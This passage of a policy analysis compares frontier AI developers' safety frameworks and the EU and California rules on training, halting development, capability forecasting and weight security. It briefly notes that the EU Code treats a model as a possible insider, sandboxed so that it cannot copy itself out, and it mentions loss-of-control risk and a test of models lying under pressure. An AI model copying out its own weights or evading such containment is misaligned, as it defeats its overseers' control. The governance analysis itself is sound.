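Their legal force is also doubtful. Since May 2026, OpenAI has used a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. As with Anthropic's policy, California probably cannot enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. The instruction to halt development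 may be such a promise, unless OpenAI has also included it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

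## What have other developers promised about training?

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic and 15 other companies promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks within set limits. Their policies now reflect that promise to very different degrees. Microsoft will pause development if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Meta and xAI will continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. Google DeepMind allows training to continue without safeguards against misuse, as long as it considers its security adequate. None of the four has a separate approval step before a training run starts.

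### The Seoul commitments

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training where appropriate. They also agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them, for example by protecting the weights of unreleased models. If a model reached a threshold, they would develop it further only if they assessed that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*).

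The agreement commits companies to little before training, because a company can decide that an early assessment is not appropriate. The promise not to develop a model could in principle stop a run before it begins, but only if the company already knew that no safeguard would be good enough. A company would rarely know that about a model that does not exist yet, so the promise mainly affects whether it continues a run after tests reveal a problem. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", according to the UK government's announcement. The agreement is voluntary and has no penalties.

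The signatories had until early 2025, when France hosted the next summit, to publish their frameworks. Meta and Microsoft published their first versions in February 2025.

### Four questions for four frameworks

Four large developers revised their frameworks in the first half of 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's legal document, came out in February. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) in June.

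| | Due before a run starts? | Tests during training? | Promise to stop development? | Weaker safeguards if rivals are careless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Nothing tied to the start | During pretraining, after it, after post-training and before release | Yes, if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | No exception, but it considers what other available models can already do |
| Google DeepMind | Nothing tied to the start | On various saved versions, "as appropriate" | No, but further development requires security it considers adequate | It may accept security that matches other developers' |
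| Meta | An outline of expected capabilities and compute, with no stated deadline | Throughout development | Past its Critical threshold, it continues only with validated safeguards | No exception |
| xAI | Nothing tied to the start | "As appropriate" | It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | No exception |

Microsoft has the most specific testing schedule. At each stage, it first runs general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, which leaves room to detect an improvement. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft then tests it for dangerous capabilities. The general benchmarks are only an indirect check, since a model's score in mathematics is weak evidence of its skill with pathogens. Microsoft could also satisfy the schedule with a single test during pretraining.

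Meta comes closest to requiring a step before training. For each frontier model, it outlines the capabilities it anticipates and the compute it expects to use, then identifies comparable models, its own or other companies', to help predict the risks. This is the first stage of Meta's process, but the company does not say it must finish the outline before training starts.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also uses capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Its central rule is that Amazon will not deploy a model that exceeds a threshold without appropriate safeguards.

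At least one Chinese framework covers development as well as deployment. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published it with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and calls for suspending development, deployment or both when a model is in the red zone. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments.

Promises to halt development were once a standard part of these policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed "Conditions for Halting Development Plans" as a common element.

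The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and xAI now each contain a commitment that could delay development, but these commitments vary greatly in strength. Anthropic's covers two unusual situations, and OpenAI's explicit halt lasts only until the company has written a standard. Google DeepMind's policy includes a condition on security but no promise to stop development.

### What would each company do after a worrying test?

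Suppose tests halfway through a training run show that the model could substantially help a small group with ordinary science degrees make a known biological weapon. The company has not yet built filters for dangerous questions, and its security is unremarkable.

Google DeepMind could continue training without the filters. It requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company, and expressly exempts "further development". It would need to protect the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals, the level of security it recommends for this ability. But it could decide that its existing security was adequate, for instance because that security matched what other developers had for similar models.

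The exemption for filters makes some sense. Nobody outside the company can query a half-trained model, so theft is the more pressing danger. Google DeepMind also applies a stricter rule to models that can speed up or automate AI research. It must have safeguards in place before staff use such a model for high-risk internal work, such as building security infrastructure, but it can continue training the model without them.

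The flexibility about security is harder to defend. If two developers each accept the other's security as a benchmark, neither has a reason to improve first. OpenAI's clause about careless competitors at least requires OpenAI to remain more protective than they are, but Google DeepMind has no such condition. Google DeepMind does reasonably argue that a model adds little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable one. That argument is much weaker for a frontier model, which by definition has few equals.

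Meta's response would depend on whether the model is dangerous before release. If the model could contribute to an attack only once released, Meta would rate it High and could continue training with stronger protection for the weights. If theft or internal use could already contribute to an attack, Meta would rate the model Critical and continue development only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A model that could help make a biological weapon would be dangerous if stolen, so there is a good case for rating it Critical.

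A Critical rating would probably pause development. Meta acknowledges that the tight access controls such a model needs are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because many staff need access to a model to improve it. But Meta promises these controls only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it does not attach to the controls for a High model. A company under pressure from competitors could argue that the strictest controls, which apply to the most dangerous models, were not commercially practicable.

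Microsoft would probably rate this model High and strengthen its security enough to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders. It would have to reduce the risk to medium or low before releasing the model, but it could keep training it while building the filters. Its promise to pause applies to a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", which may not include a risk it has not mitigated yet.

Any pause by Microsoft would last until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". Microsoft's promise is less developed for dangers other than weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work. Microsoft lists loss of control as a risk it tracks but has set no thresholds for it, so it is unclear what test result would lead to a pause.

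xAI would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, with a margin of safety. Its framework gives no figure or example that would settle the matter in this case.

### Which frameworks have changed since February 2026?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Meta was the first to give grounds for that worry. On 7 April, six weeks after the rewrite, it changed the measure for a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta did not mention Anthropic in its change log.

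Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous", and in some respects it is. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the model was an essential factor. Now it is usually enough for the model to be a material factor, so more models should reach a threshold. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers and named the executives responsible. However, the consequences of reaching a threshold are now less severe.

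Google DeepMind's April revision mostly tightened its Frontier Safety Framework. The company raised its recommended security for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and added lower thresholds to catch risks that are significant but not yet severe. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described the update as an improvement overall, but found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

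xAI moved in both directions. The version that xAI (2025) issued on 30 December contained two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI planned to add more such thresholds. The June version has no numerical thresholds at all. It does contain the promise to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable, in wording that closely follows the EU's Code of Practice.

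The MASK condition was very weak, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. But people outside xAI could have run the test and caught a model that failed, which they can't do with a standard of "acceptable".

The heads of these companies went further in public than their companies' policies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow development. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Neither endorsement set a threshold or committed a company to a delay, and Berkowitz questioned whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

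### Can a developer be trusted to judge itself?

The company making each of these promises also decides when it applies. It chooses the threshold, designs the test and interprets the result, and it can rewrite the policy if the result is still inconvenient. So a company could continue a dangerous training run without openly breaking its promise.

Choosing the threshold alone gives a company wide discretion. One of Meta's conditions for releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge is that the model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a particular test. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the model's safeguards, so a model could give unsafe answers to as many as 60% of those attacks and still meet this condition. Meta has other conditions and says it may demand more for riskier models, but no outsider had to agree that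 40% was enough.

Google DeepMind also has discretion in how it interprets test results. It sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon become dangerous. If a model reaches one and the company concludes that the danger is still distant, it may move the threshold. This is sometimes the right response, because a badly designed test can raise false alarms. But staff could also reach that conclusion because they want the project to continue, and an outsider would have trouble telling which reason led to the change.

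Meta rewrote its "Stop" promise after 14 months, which shows how easily a company can change such a commitment. There is no sign that any model ever triggered it.

The objection is strongest against promises that depend on words like "acceptable" or "sufficient", and weaker against promises to do something specific. Microsoft's staff, for example, would know if the company had not run its benchmarks during pretraining. Publishing a promise also has some value, even if the company later backs down. Anyone can see that Meta removed the word "Stop", because Meta recorded the change.

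Outsiders can also compare the policies with one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses each company against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management standards in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Such comparisons put pressure on companies with weak policies, but they cannot show whether a company follows its policy.

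### When can a law enforce the promise?

A published promise may no longer be voluntary, because California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and New York soon will. Each company still writes its own promises, but it is no longer the only judge of whether it has kept them.

Suppose Microsoft trains a model that the California law covers and skips the tests it promised to run during pretraining. The Attorney General could compare the company's records with its framework and sue. The promise to pause would be harder to enforce, because the state would have to prove that Microsoft had identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate and had kept going anyway. A memo from Microsoft's safety staff saying so would be strong evidence. Without one, Microsoft could reply that it had expected to find a solution.

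The other frameworks would give the Attorney General less to enforce, because their promises are worded in ways that make them difficult to break. xAI says it "may" run smaller evaluations at certain points, such as after a serious incident, but none of its examples is a stage of training. Google DeepMind applies its process to models in development "as appropriate".

How likely a promise is to be binding also depends on which document contains it, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for their legal duties. Microsoft uses the California, New York and EU laws to define which models its framework covers, and xAI stated that its December framework complied with California's law. Promises in the Microsoft and xAI frameworks are therefore more likely to be binding.

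This makes xAI's deletion of its numbers more important. Under the December version, xAI would have breached its framework, and arguably state law, by deploying a model that answered 1 in 10 of the restricted questions. Under the June version, the state would have to argue about whether the risk was acceptable. xAI does not explain the deletion in the new framework, and legal liability may have had nothing to do with it. But any company's lawyers would prefer the June version. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so the law can hold a company to a promise only until the company replaces it.

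The EU's AI Office can also question a company's criteria for acceptable risk if the company signed the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to justify those criteria. If Google decides that a model with dangerous abilities needs only adequate security during training, the office can ask why. It cannot rely on the Code to question Meta, which did not sign.

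## Does any rule require a forecast of a model's capabilities?

No law in force in the United States or the EU requires a developer to predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The closest provision is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, under which companies estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised forecasts in their 2023 policies. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to make a forecast before each training run, while OpenAI has kept some of its rules about how to respond to a forecast.

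EU law requires a compute estimate, but this is not a capability forecast because it does not show whether the model could, for example, break into a power company's network.

### Anthropic's forecasts before and after testing

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to forecast a model's capabilities internally before each training run, including the likelihood that it would reach the next safety level. But it called these forecasts "not hard commitments" and said they were meant only to inform people such as its executives or board. Even if staff had put the chance of reaching ASL-3 at 60%, the company would not have had to act on the forecast. It could have started the run and waited for its tests to give a warning.

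Anthropic had designed those tests, and the safety buffer around them, to work without forecasts, but they could not give the company much time to prepare. Suppose better security takes nine months to build and a training run takes three. After a test halfway through the run, the company could stop training before the model became too dangerous, but it would then have to pause for many months. With a good forecast a year earlier, it could have avoided most of that pause, so it is a little surprising that Anthropic gave its forecasts no role in planning security.

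By version 2.2, forecasting had become the last step in a full assessment of an existing model. Anthropic would informally estimate how likely the model's test results were to improve before the next round of testing. To do this, it would guess how much the widely available techniques for drawing out a model's abilities would improve, and how the model would then perform on the same tasks. Anthropic said it wanted to make these forecasts reliable enough for judgments about risk, which implies that they were not yet that reliable.

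Under the policy's text, though, the later forecast mattered more than the earlier one. It was one of four things Anthropic had to complete to show that a model was far enough below a threshold to keep its existing safeguards. Without that showing, Anthropic would have to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. Omitting the forecast could therefore have had consequences, but the policy specified none for an inaccurate forecast. The forecast also concerned what people might later get an existing model to do, so it would have been of little use in predicting the capabilities of a larger successor.

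Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, does not require a forecast before a training run starts. But its two promises to delay depend on predicting whether Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model and whether its competitors will too. Anthropic can use its own training results for the first prediction, but it has to guess at its competitors' progress because they keep their results secret.

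### When OpenAI's forecasts were supposed to change its plans

OpenAI relied more on forecasts. In 2023, it said that many safeguards for dangerous models, such as stronger security, take a long time to put in place. It therefore planned to study how dangerous abilities grew with scale and to draw up an internal "preparedness roadmap". Its safety rules applied when a model reached a given level of risk or when the company forecast that it would.

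For example, OpenAI committed that if it forecast a model would reach high risk, before counting any protections, it would start strengthening its security and finish by the time the model reached that level.

OpenAI illustrated this with an imaginary case in which its staff discover a much better way of prompting a model. They update their scaling estimates and project that the company will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, when a new model finishes training. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI then stops training and developing that model until it has safeguards that would bring the risk down to high or below. It also strengthens its security and, if it can find a qualified outside auditor, has the safeguards checked before continuing towards the critical level.

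In this example, OpenAI stops a training run because of a prediction alone, which nothing in Anthropic's policy required. But the example is stricter than the rule it illustrates, which required safeguards only "by the time we reach that risk level". Under that wording, OpenAI could have kept training for most of those six months while it built the safeguards.

The 2025 framework kept three of these ideas in some form. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a model could pose a severe risk during development, the company will choose a suitable saved version and apply the framework to it before release. If a model covered by the framework appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. A model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical capability needs additional safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release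 it.

These provisions cover what OpenAI will do once it has made a worrying forecast, but they do not require it to make one before a training run. If the company makes no forecast, it never triggers the extra safeguards. Even a rough forecast a few months before OpenAI tested Astra would have given the company more time to strengthen its defenses.

### Predicting the compute at which a model crosses a threshold

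METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers still some way behind the frontier, turns a compute estimate into a rough capability forecast. The developer picks some cheap public tests of general ability and of skills related to biology, hacking and AI research. It sets a threshold score for each, well below what human experts and leading models achieve. It then fits a scaling law, a formula relating training compute to test scores, and uses it to predict how much compute would take its models past those thresholds.

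Suppose a developer has trained three models, using 1, 4 and 16 units of compute, and they scored 28, 36 and 44 on a test of laboratory protocols. Each fourfold increase in compute has added 8 points. If the threshold is 60, the developer is two such increases away and should expect to cross it at

16 × 4² = 256 units.

A run of 64 units should score about 52, comfortably below the threshold. Now suppose that better data raises the gain to 10 points for each fourfold increase. The developer then needs only 1.6 of them, and crosses the threshold at

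16 × 4^1.6 ≈ 147 units.

A run of 64 units would still be safe by this measure, with a score of 54, but a run of 200 units would not be, even though it looked safe under the original forecast. Small steps therefore leave more room for error. The straight line is also a simplification, since scores flatten as they approach 100%.

Under the sample policy, staff would periodically share their forecasts with the chief executive and the rest of the company. Every three to six months, they would also give an outside auditor their test scores, along with their scaling laws or their estimates of when a model might cross a threshold. Once a model crossed one, the developer would follow stricter rules, with more thorough tests and stronger safeguards.

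Those stricter rules contain the most demanding forecasting duty in any of these documents. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer would have to write a safety case arguing, from test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behavior, that the next step would not take it past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside organization would have to approve the case. The developer would have to stop at the scale it allowed, and would need a new case to go further.

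This makes a forecast work like a licence, with a private reviewer instead of a government. The template also limits the damage from a bad forecast by requiring the developer to repeat the full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. But the template isn't binding unless a company adopts it. METR also warns that the stricter rules may not be adequate for companies developing the most advanced models, whose forecasts matter most. Its comparison scores come mostly from 2024 models, so a developer using the template today would need newer scores.

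### The EU Code's timeline estimates

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires every signatory to include a forecast in its safety framework. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the company must estimate, for each systemic risk for which it has defined risk tiers, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

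Suppose a company has four tiers for cyberattacks, with its public model at tier 2 and an internal research model at tier 3. The estimate should then concern tier 4, because the clause refers to any of the company's existing models. There is always a tier to forecast, since the Code requires at least one that the model has not reached.

The Code names four risks for which a company must always define tiers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If tiers are unsuitable for any other risk the company identifies, it can use different criteria and does not have to give an estimate. OpenAI, a signatory, lists tiers for these four risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so it should be giving the AI Office at least four estimates.

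#### What an estimate looks like

An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A company that entered 4, 11 and 30 months for cyberattacks would be estimating a 10% chance of crossing the next tier within 4 months, a 50% chance within 11 months, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 30 months.

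A requirement that accepts a range is much easier to satisfy. "Between three months and five years" has the right form but would be almost useless for planning security. The main protection against this is the requirement to justify the estimate, because the AI Office can ask why the range is so wide.

The estimates concern the company's overall progress, so they do not predict the result of any particular training run. If the company above starts a run that will finish in three months, its estimate implies a less than 10% chance that the new model will cross the tier. But if it has three models in training at once, the AI Office cannot tell which one the company thinks might cross it. The Office would have to compare the timeline with the compute estimates in the company's notifications, and even then it would partly be guessing.

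The timing is also loose. The estimate is part of the framework, and a newcomer may not have to confirm its framework until after a short pretraining run is over. After that, the company updates the framework as appropriate and reviews it at least every 12 months once its model is on the market. In the review, the company has to consider how it expects to develop its models over the following year. Companies must also make best efforts to collect information relevant to the estimates from models already in use, for example by monitoring how people misuse them.

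#### Pooled forecasts

Companies may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates they produce together with other developers. Averaging several independent forecasts usually removes some of their individual errors, and a company may be more willing to admit that danger is close if its competitors are making similar predictions. Pooling forecasts also lets each company contribute to a combined estimate without revealing its own plans.

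However, an industry average can hide the company that is furthest ahead. Suppose five developers privately expect to cross a tier in 4, 14, 16, 18 and 20 months. The average is 14.4 months, more than three times as long as the leader expects, and the leader's model will create the danger first. Averaging also doesn't correct a shared mistake, such as assuming that last year's rate of progress will continue. The Code still makes each signatory responsible for an estimate about its own models, so a company should use a pooled figure only as a starting point.

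#### Who can read them

The AI Office receives the estimates in full, as part of the unredacted framework, but the public may never see them. A company has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can also remove sensitive commercial information, and the date when it expects its next big advance is highly sensitive.

This secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking old forecasts against what happened. But it probably makes the forecasts more honest, because a company that had to publish a 30% chance of crossing a bioweapons tier by next summer would consider headlines and its share price as well as the evidence.

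### Other predictions in the Code

Several other provisions of the Code depend on what a company expects its models to do, and some may matter more than the timeline estimates.

The most practical forecasting requirement concerns security. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to decide which attackers it intends to keep out, taking into account at least the "current and expected capabilities" of its models. If a company's present model would interest only ordinary criminals, but it expects the next one to interest a foreign intelligence service, it cannot base its security goal on the present model alone. It may introduce the protections in stages as the model becomes more capable. This measure makes a forecast affect a particular safeguard, which the clause on timelines does not do by itself.

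The report that a signatory sends the AI Office at release also has to look ahead. The company must describe in general terms:

- the techniques and resources it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including help from other AI models;
- how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones in their capabilities and tendencies;
- any new or substantially improved safeguards it plans for them.

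This is closer to a forecast about the next model than the timeline estimate is. A company that releases a model every few months will often be preparing its next training run when it writes the report, so the AI Office may get a preview before training starts. But the deadline depends on when the old model is released, not when the new run starts, and a high-level description need not include any probabilities.

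Measure 3.1 requires a company to gather information about each risk through research that does not involve testing a model. The eight suggested methods include web searches, interviews with experts, and forecasts of general trends in algorithmic efficiency, compute, data and energy use, so a company could comply without making any forecasts. Any forecasts it did make would be about the inputs to AI progress, and knowing that the industry will have three times as much compute next year is not enough to predict whether a model will be able to design a pathogen.

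The timeline estimates might still have some force through Measure 4.2, which requires a company to act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. If a company estimated an even chance of crossing a tier within three months and had not built the safeguards for that tier, it would have trouble telling the AI Office that nobody could have foreseen the problem, because its own estimate would be evidence against it. However, the Code describes information about future developments as "subject to change", so an estimate is not a commitment, and a company can revise it when the evidence changes.

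### Who sees a forecast, and what depends on it?

| | What the developer predicts | Who sees it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | The abilities of the model it is about to train | People such as executives or the board | Nothing |
| Anthropic, 2025 | How an existing model's test results may improve | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, as part of the assessment | Part of the case for keeping existing safeguards |
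| OpenAI, 2023 | Changes in the level of catastrophic risk | The Safety Advisory Group, company leadership and the board, every month | Security and other safeguards, due by the time the model reaches the level |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Whether a model will reach Critical | OpenAI, with oversight by the Safety Advisory Group | Extra safeguards during development |
| METR's template | The compute at which a model will cross a threshold | Staff, the chief executive and an outside auditor | How far the developer may scale up |
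| EU Code | When the company will cross its next risk tier | The AI Office | No safeguard directly |

None of these provisions penalizes a forecast that turns out to be wrong. That is reasonable, since even careful forecasters are sometimes wrong, and fining them for it would encourage vague predictions. However, a company that published a forecast its own staff did not believe could be violating California's SB 53, which prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though someone would have to prove what the staff believed.

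The usual answer to a wrong forecast is to test the model and correct the mistake. The Code also requires a company to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to take account of uncertainties, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company that was surprised by its last two models should leave more room for the third. This is the closest any of these documents comes to imposing a consequence on a developer for a wrong forecast, though the company determines the size of the margin itself.

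### How far ahead can a developer see?

Developers can predict a model's loss quite well, but that isn't enough to forecast dangerous abilities. They also have to predict how quickly general ability will grow, then what the model will be able to do at that level, and whether those skills would help someone cause real harm.

The rate of progress can change within months, as it did in the pretraining results that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed. Anyone who extended OpenAI's earlier trend into 2026 would have been badly wrong about the loss, and any forecast that depended on it would probably have predicted events too late.

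An example shows how such an error affects a safety plan. In its example framework, METR defines a dangerous level of hacking ability as solving, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose a company's best model can now do this with one-hour challenges, and the length it can manage has been doubling every six months. Eight hours is three doublings away, so the company expects its models to reach the dangerous level in 18 months. Its new security system will take a year to build, so it decides to start in six months.

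If the doubling time then falls to three months, the model will cross the line after nine months. The security system will have been under construction for only three months, and the company will have to choose between training without it and pausing for nine months. If the company had started building at once, the system would have been only three months late. Even if the original forecast had been right, the company would have lost little by starting early, apart from paying for the system sooner.

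The later steps of the prediction are harder to quantify. METR notes that benchmark scores do not translate clearly into a capacity for real harm. A company could predict its next model's score on a biology test to within a point and still be wrong about whether the model would help a terrorist. Post-training makes prediction harder still, because a new method can appear between the forecast and the end of development. For researchers who want to forecast better, METR lists work on expert forecasts of dangerous capabilities, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and ways to predict the abilities of AI agents.

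### Should a forecast be binding?

The best reason to require forecasts is that some safeguards take longer to build than a model takes to train. A company that waits for a test result may have to either pause or continue without those safeguards, and companies under pressure from competitors do not like to pause. A forecast lets the company decide earlier, when it has more options. It also makes people write down what they expect before they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run and want it to succeed.

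Forecasts could also help regulators. The EU's understaffed AI Office could focus on a company that forecast a 30% chance of its model reaching a dangerous capability tier before turning to one that forecast 1%. Over several years, the office would learn which companies tend to underestimate their models.

Critics can fairly object that the forecasts would be unreliable, but how much this matters depends on how the rule uses them. A company that wrongly predicts danger spends money on better security earlier than it needed to, whereas one that wrongly predicts safety may have a dangerous model that nobody has prepared for. So it makes sense to bring safeguards forward when a forecast is alarming, but not to remove them when it is reassuring. The early drafts of SB 1047 instead offered an exemption to developers who could predict that their models would be safe.

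METR's template also lets a developer proceed based on a reassuring forecast. It is better designed than the exemption because an outsider has to approve the argument and the permission ends at a certain scale. But it would still depend on reviewers being able to recognize a bad forecast, and it isn't clear that anyone can do this reliably for a frontier model.

The harder objection is that companies would understate the risk in their forecasts. Suppose a law required a company to have stronger security before any run with at least a 10% chance of crossing a dangerous tier. Many forecasts would come out at 8%. The assumptions are uncertain enough that a team could reach 8% or 15% in good faith, and the team would know that 8% was more convenient. Companies already have a reason to doubt test results that would lead to a pause, and forecasts are easier to dispute than test results.

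Catching them would also take a long time. Suppose a company makes one forecast a year for each of the Code's four main risks, each giving a date before which it sees only a 10% chance of crossing the next tier. After three years it has made 12 forecasts. Even if they were all honest and well judged, and the outcomes were independent, the company would still have about an 11% chance of crossing three or more tiers early. Three early crossings would therefore be suspicious but would not prove much. In practice the outcomes are related, because one general advance can improve a model's skill at both biology and hacking, and this makes the record even harder to interpret.

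A regulator has better ways to discover that a company has shaded its forecast than waiting for the results. Companies also make forecasts to decide how many chips to buy and to tell investors what their next model will do. If a company tells investors that its next model will do the work of a senior software engineer, but tells the AI Office that it expects no great change in hacking ability, an official should ask about the difference. Employees could report that managers had changed the numbers. An outside group could also make its own forecast from the same evidence, and the rule could use the more worrying of the two.

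This last arrangement seems the most promising, provided that the consequence is modest. Companies would fight very hard against a forecast that could cancel a training run, and the regulator would often have too little evidence to win. A company would have less reason to fight a forecast that brought a security upgrade forward by six months, and it would probably need the upgrade anyway.

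## Does any rule require safeguards to be built into training?

Developers can build safeguards into training in three ways. They can protect the run by securing the weights and code and keeping the ability to shut it down. They can monitor the run by testing the model at intervals and tracking what it does. They can shape the model by filtering hazardous material out of its training data or by training it to behave as they intend.

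EU law requires companies to protect the training of models with systemic risk, and signatories of the Code of Practice must also monitor it. Neither American nor European law prescribes how developers shape the model. Developers must decide on data filtering before any other safeguard matters, but the EU mentions it only as an example in the Code, which is voluntary.

### Which rules cover which safeguards?

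In the table, "must" in a company's policy means only that the company worded its promise firmly. It can still rewrite the promise.

| Rule or policy | Safeguard during training | Kind | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Cybersecurity and a full shutdown capability | Protecting | Must |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | A published account of how a large developer secures unreleased weights | Protecting | Must describe and follow it; no minimum |
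| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity | Protecting | Must |
| EU Code | Listed security measures or equivalents | Protecting | Must, for signatories |
| EU Code | Lighter tests at trigger points | Watching | Must, for signatories |
| EU Code | Filtering of training data | Shaping | Example only |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | ASL-3 security once a model reaches the weapons threshold | Protecting | Must |
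| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Stronger security for a High model | Protecting | Must |
| OpenAI, 2026 posts | Monitoring of reinforcement learning with tools | Watching | Must |
| OpenAI, safety case guidelines | A safety case that covers alignment training | Shaping | Should |
| Google DeepMind | A security level for each dangerous ability | Protecting | Should |
| Meta | Tighter control of the weights | Protecting | Must for a High model; where practicable for a Critical one |
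| Microsoft | Tests during pretraining and after later stages | Watching | Must |
| xAI | Smaller evaluations at certain points | Watching | May |

Only two entries in the table concern how training shapes the model, and both are weak. OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, which starts after the company has chosen the pretraining data.

### Why security comes first

During a training run, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and a thief could take any of them. Late in a frontier run, a checkpoint may already be stronger than any model available for download, and the thief can continue training it.

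A security rule also requires little foresight, because it can work whatever the model's abilities turn out to be. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the developer lets no more than 50 gigabytes a day leave the system that holds it, copying the whole model out by that route takes at least 40 days, which gives the security team that long to notice.

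Security is also an established field with standards and auditors, and companies already want to keep their models away from competitors. Legislators who require security are therefore mostly asking companies to do more of what they would do anyway. SB 1047's list of pre-training duties began with security and the ability to carry out a shutdown, and even in 2023 Anthropic's containment measures were mainly about theft.

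### The Code's security measures

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to protect a model and its physical infrastructure throughout the lifecycle, until they publish the weights for download or securely delete them. The attackers that a signatory plans to keep out, its "Security Goal", must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The signatory then carries out the measures in an appendix, which cover ordinary office security as well as:

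- Stored weights. The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, sets alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypts the weights, and restricts entry to data centres.
- Weights in use. Only approved people and software have access, and the company reviews the approvals at least every six months. It also checks the software for flaws and limits how much data can leave.
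- Insiders. The company runs background checks on staff who could reach the weights. The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider, so the company must also isolate it in sandboxes to stop it copying itself out.
- Assurance. The company attacks its own defences, pays outsiders to find flaws, and keeps a team ready to respond to alerts. It brings in independent reviewers if its own expertise falls short.

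Most of these measures concern unreleased weights, so they matter mainly during training and internal use. The Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with pretraining, so a signatory needs a goal and basic protections from the first day and can add the rest in stages. For example, it could start with encryption and the register, then, before the model reaches the next risk tier, add specialised hardware that shields the weights while they are in use.

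Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. The better reading is that a company must still protect a frontier run from the start, because the Commission treats the run and the finished model as one model, and the Security Goal has to reflect expected capabilities as well as current ones. Read literally, though, the exemption would cover every frontier run in its early days, because a new model can do nothing at first. A company that wanted to delay its spending could argue for the literal reading.

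The appendix also contains the Code's firmest requirement about training data. Signatories must check the data for tampering or find another way to reduce the risk of sabotage. This helps protect against planted harmful material, but it doesn't require signatories to remove a genuine paper on how to make a virus more transmissible.

### The Code's safety mitigations

Commitment 5 covers safeguards in the model and around it. They must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to get round them, and they must keep the risk acceptable throughout the lifecycle. The final text gives eight examples:

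1. filtering and cleaning the training data;
2. monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model;
3. changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse some requests;
4. widening access in stages;
5. giving other people tools to reduce the risk;
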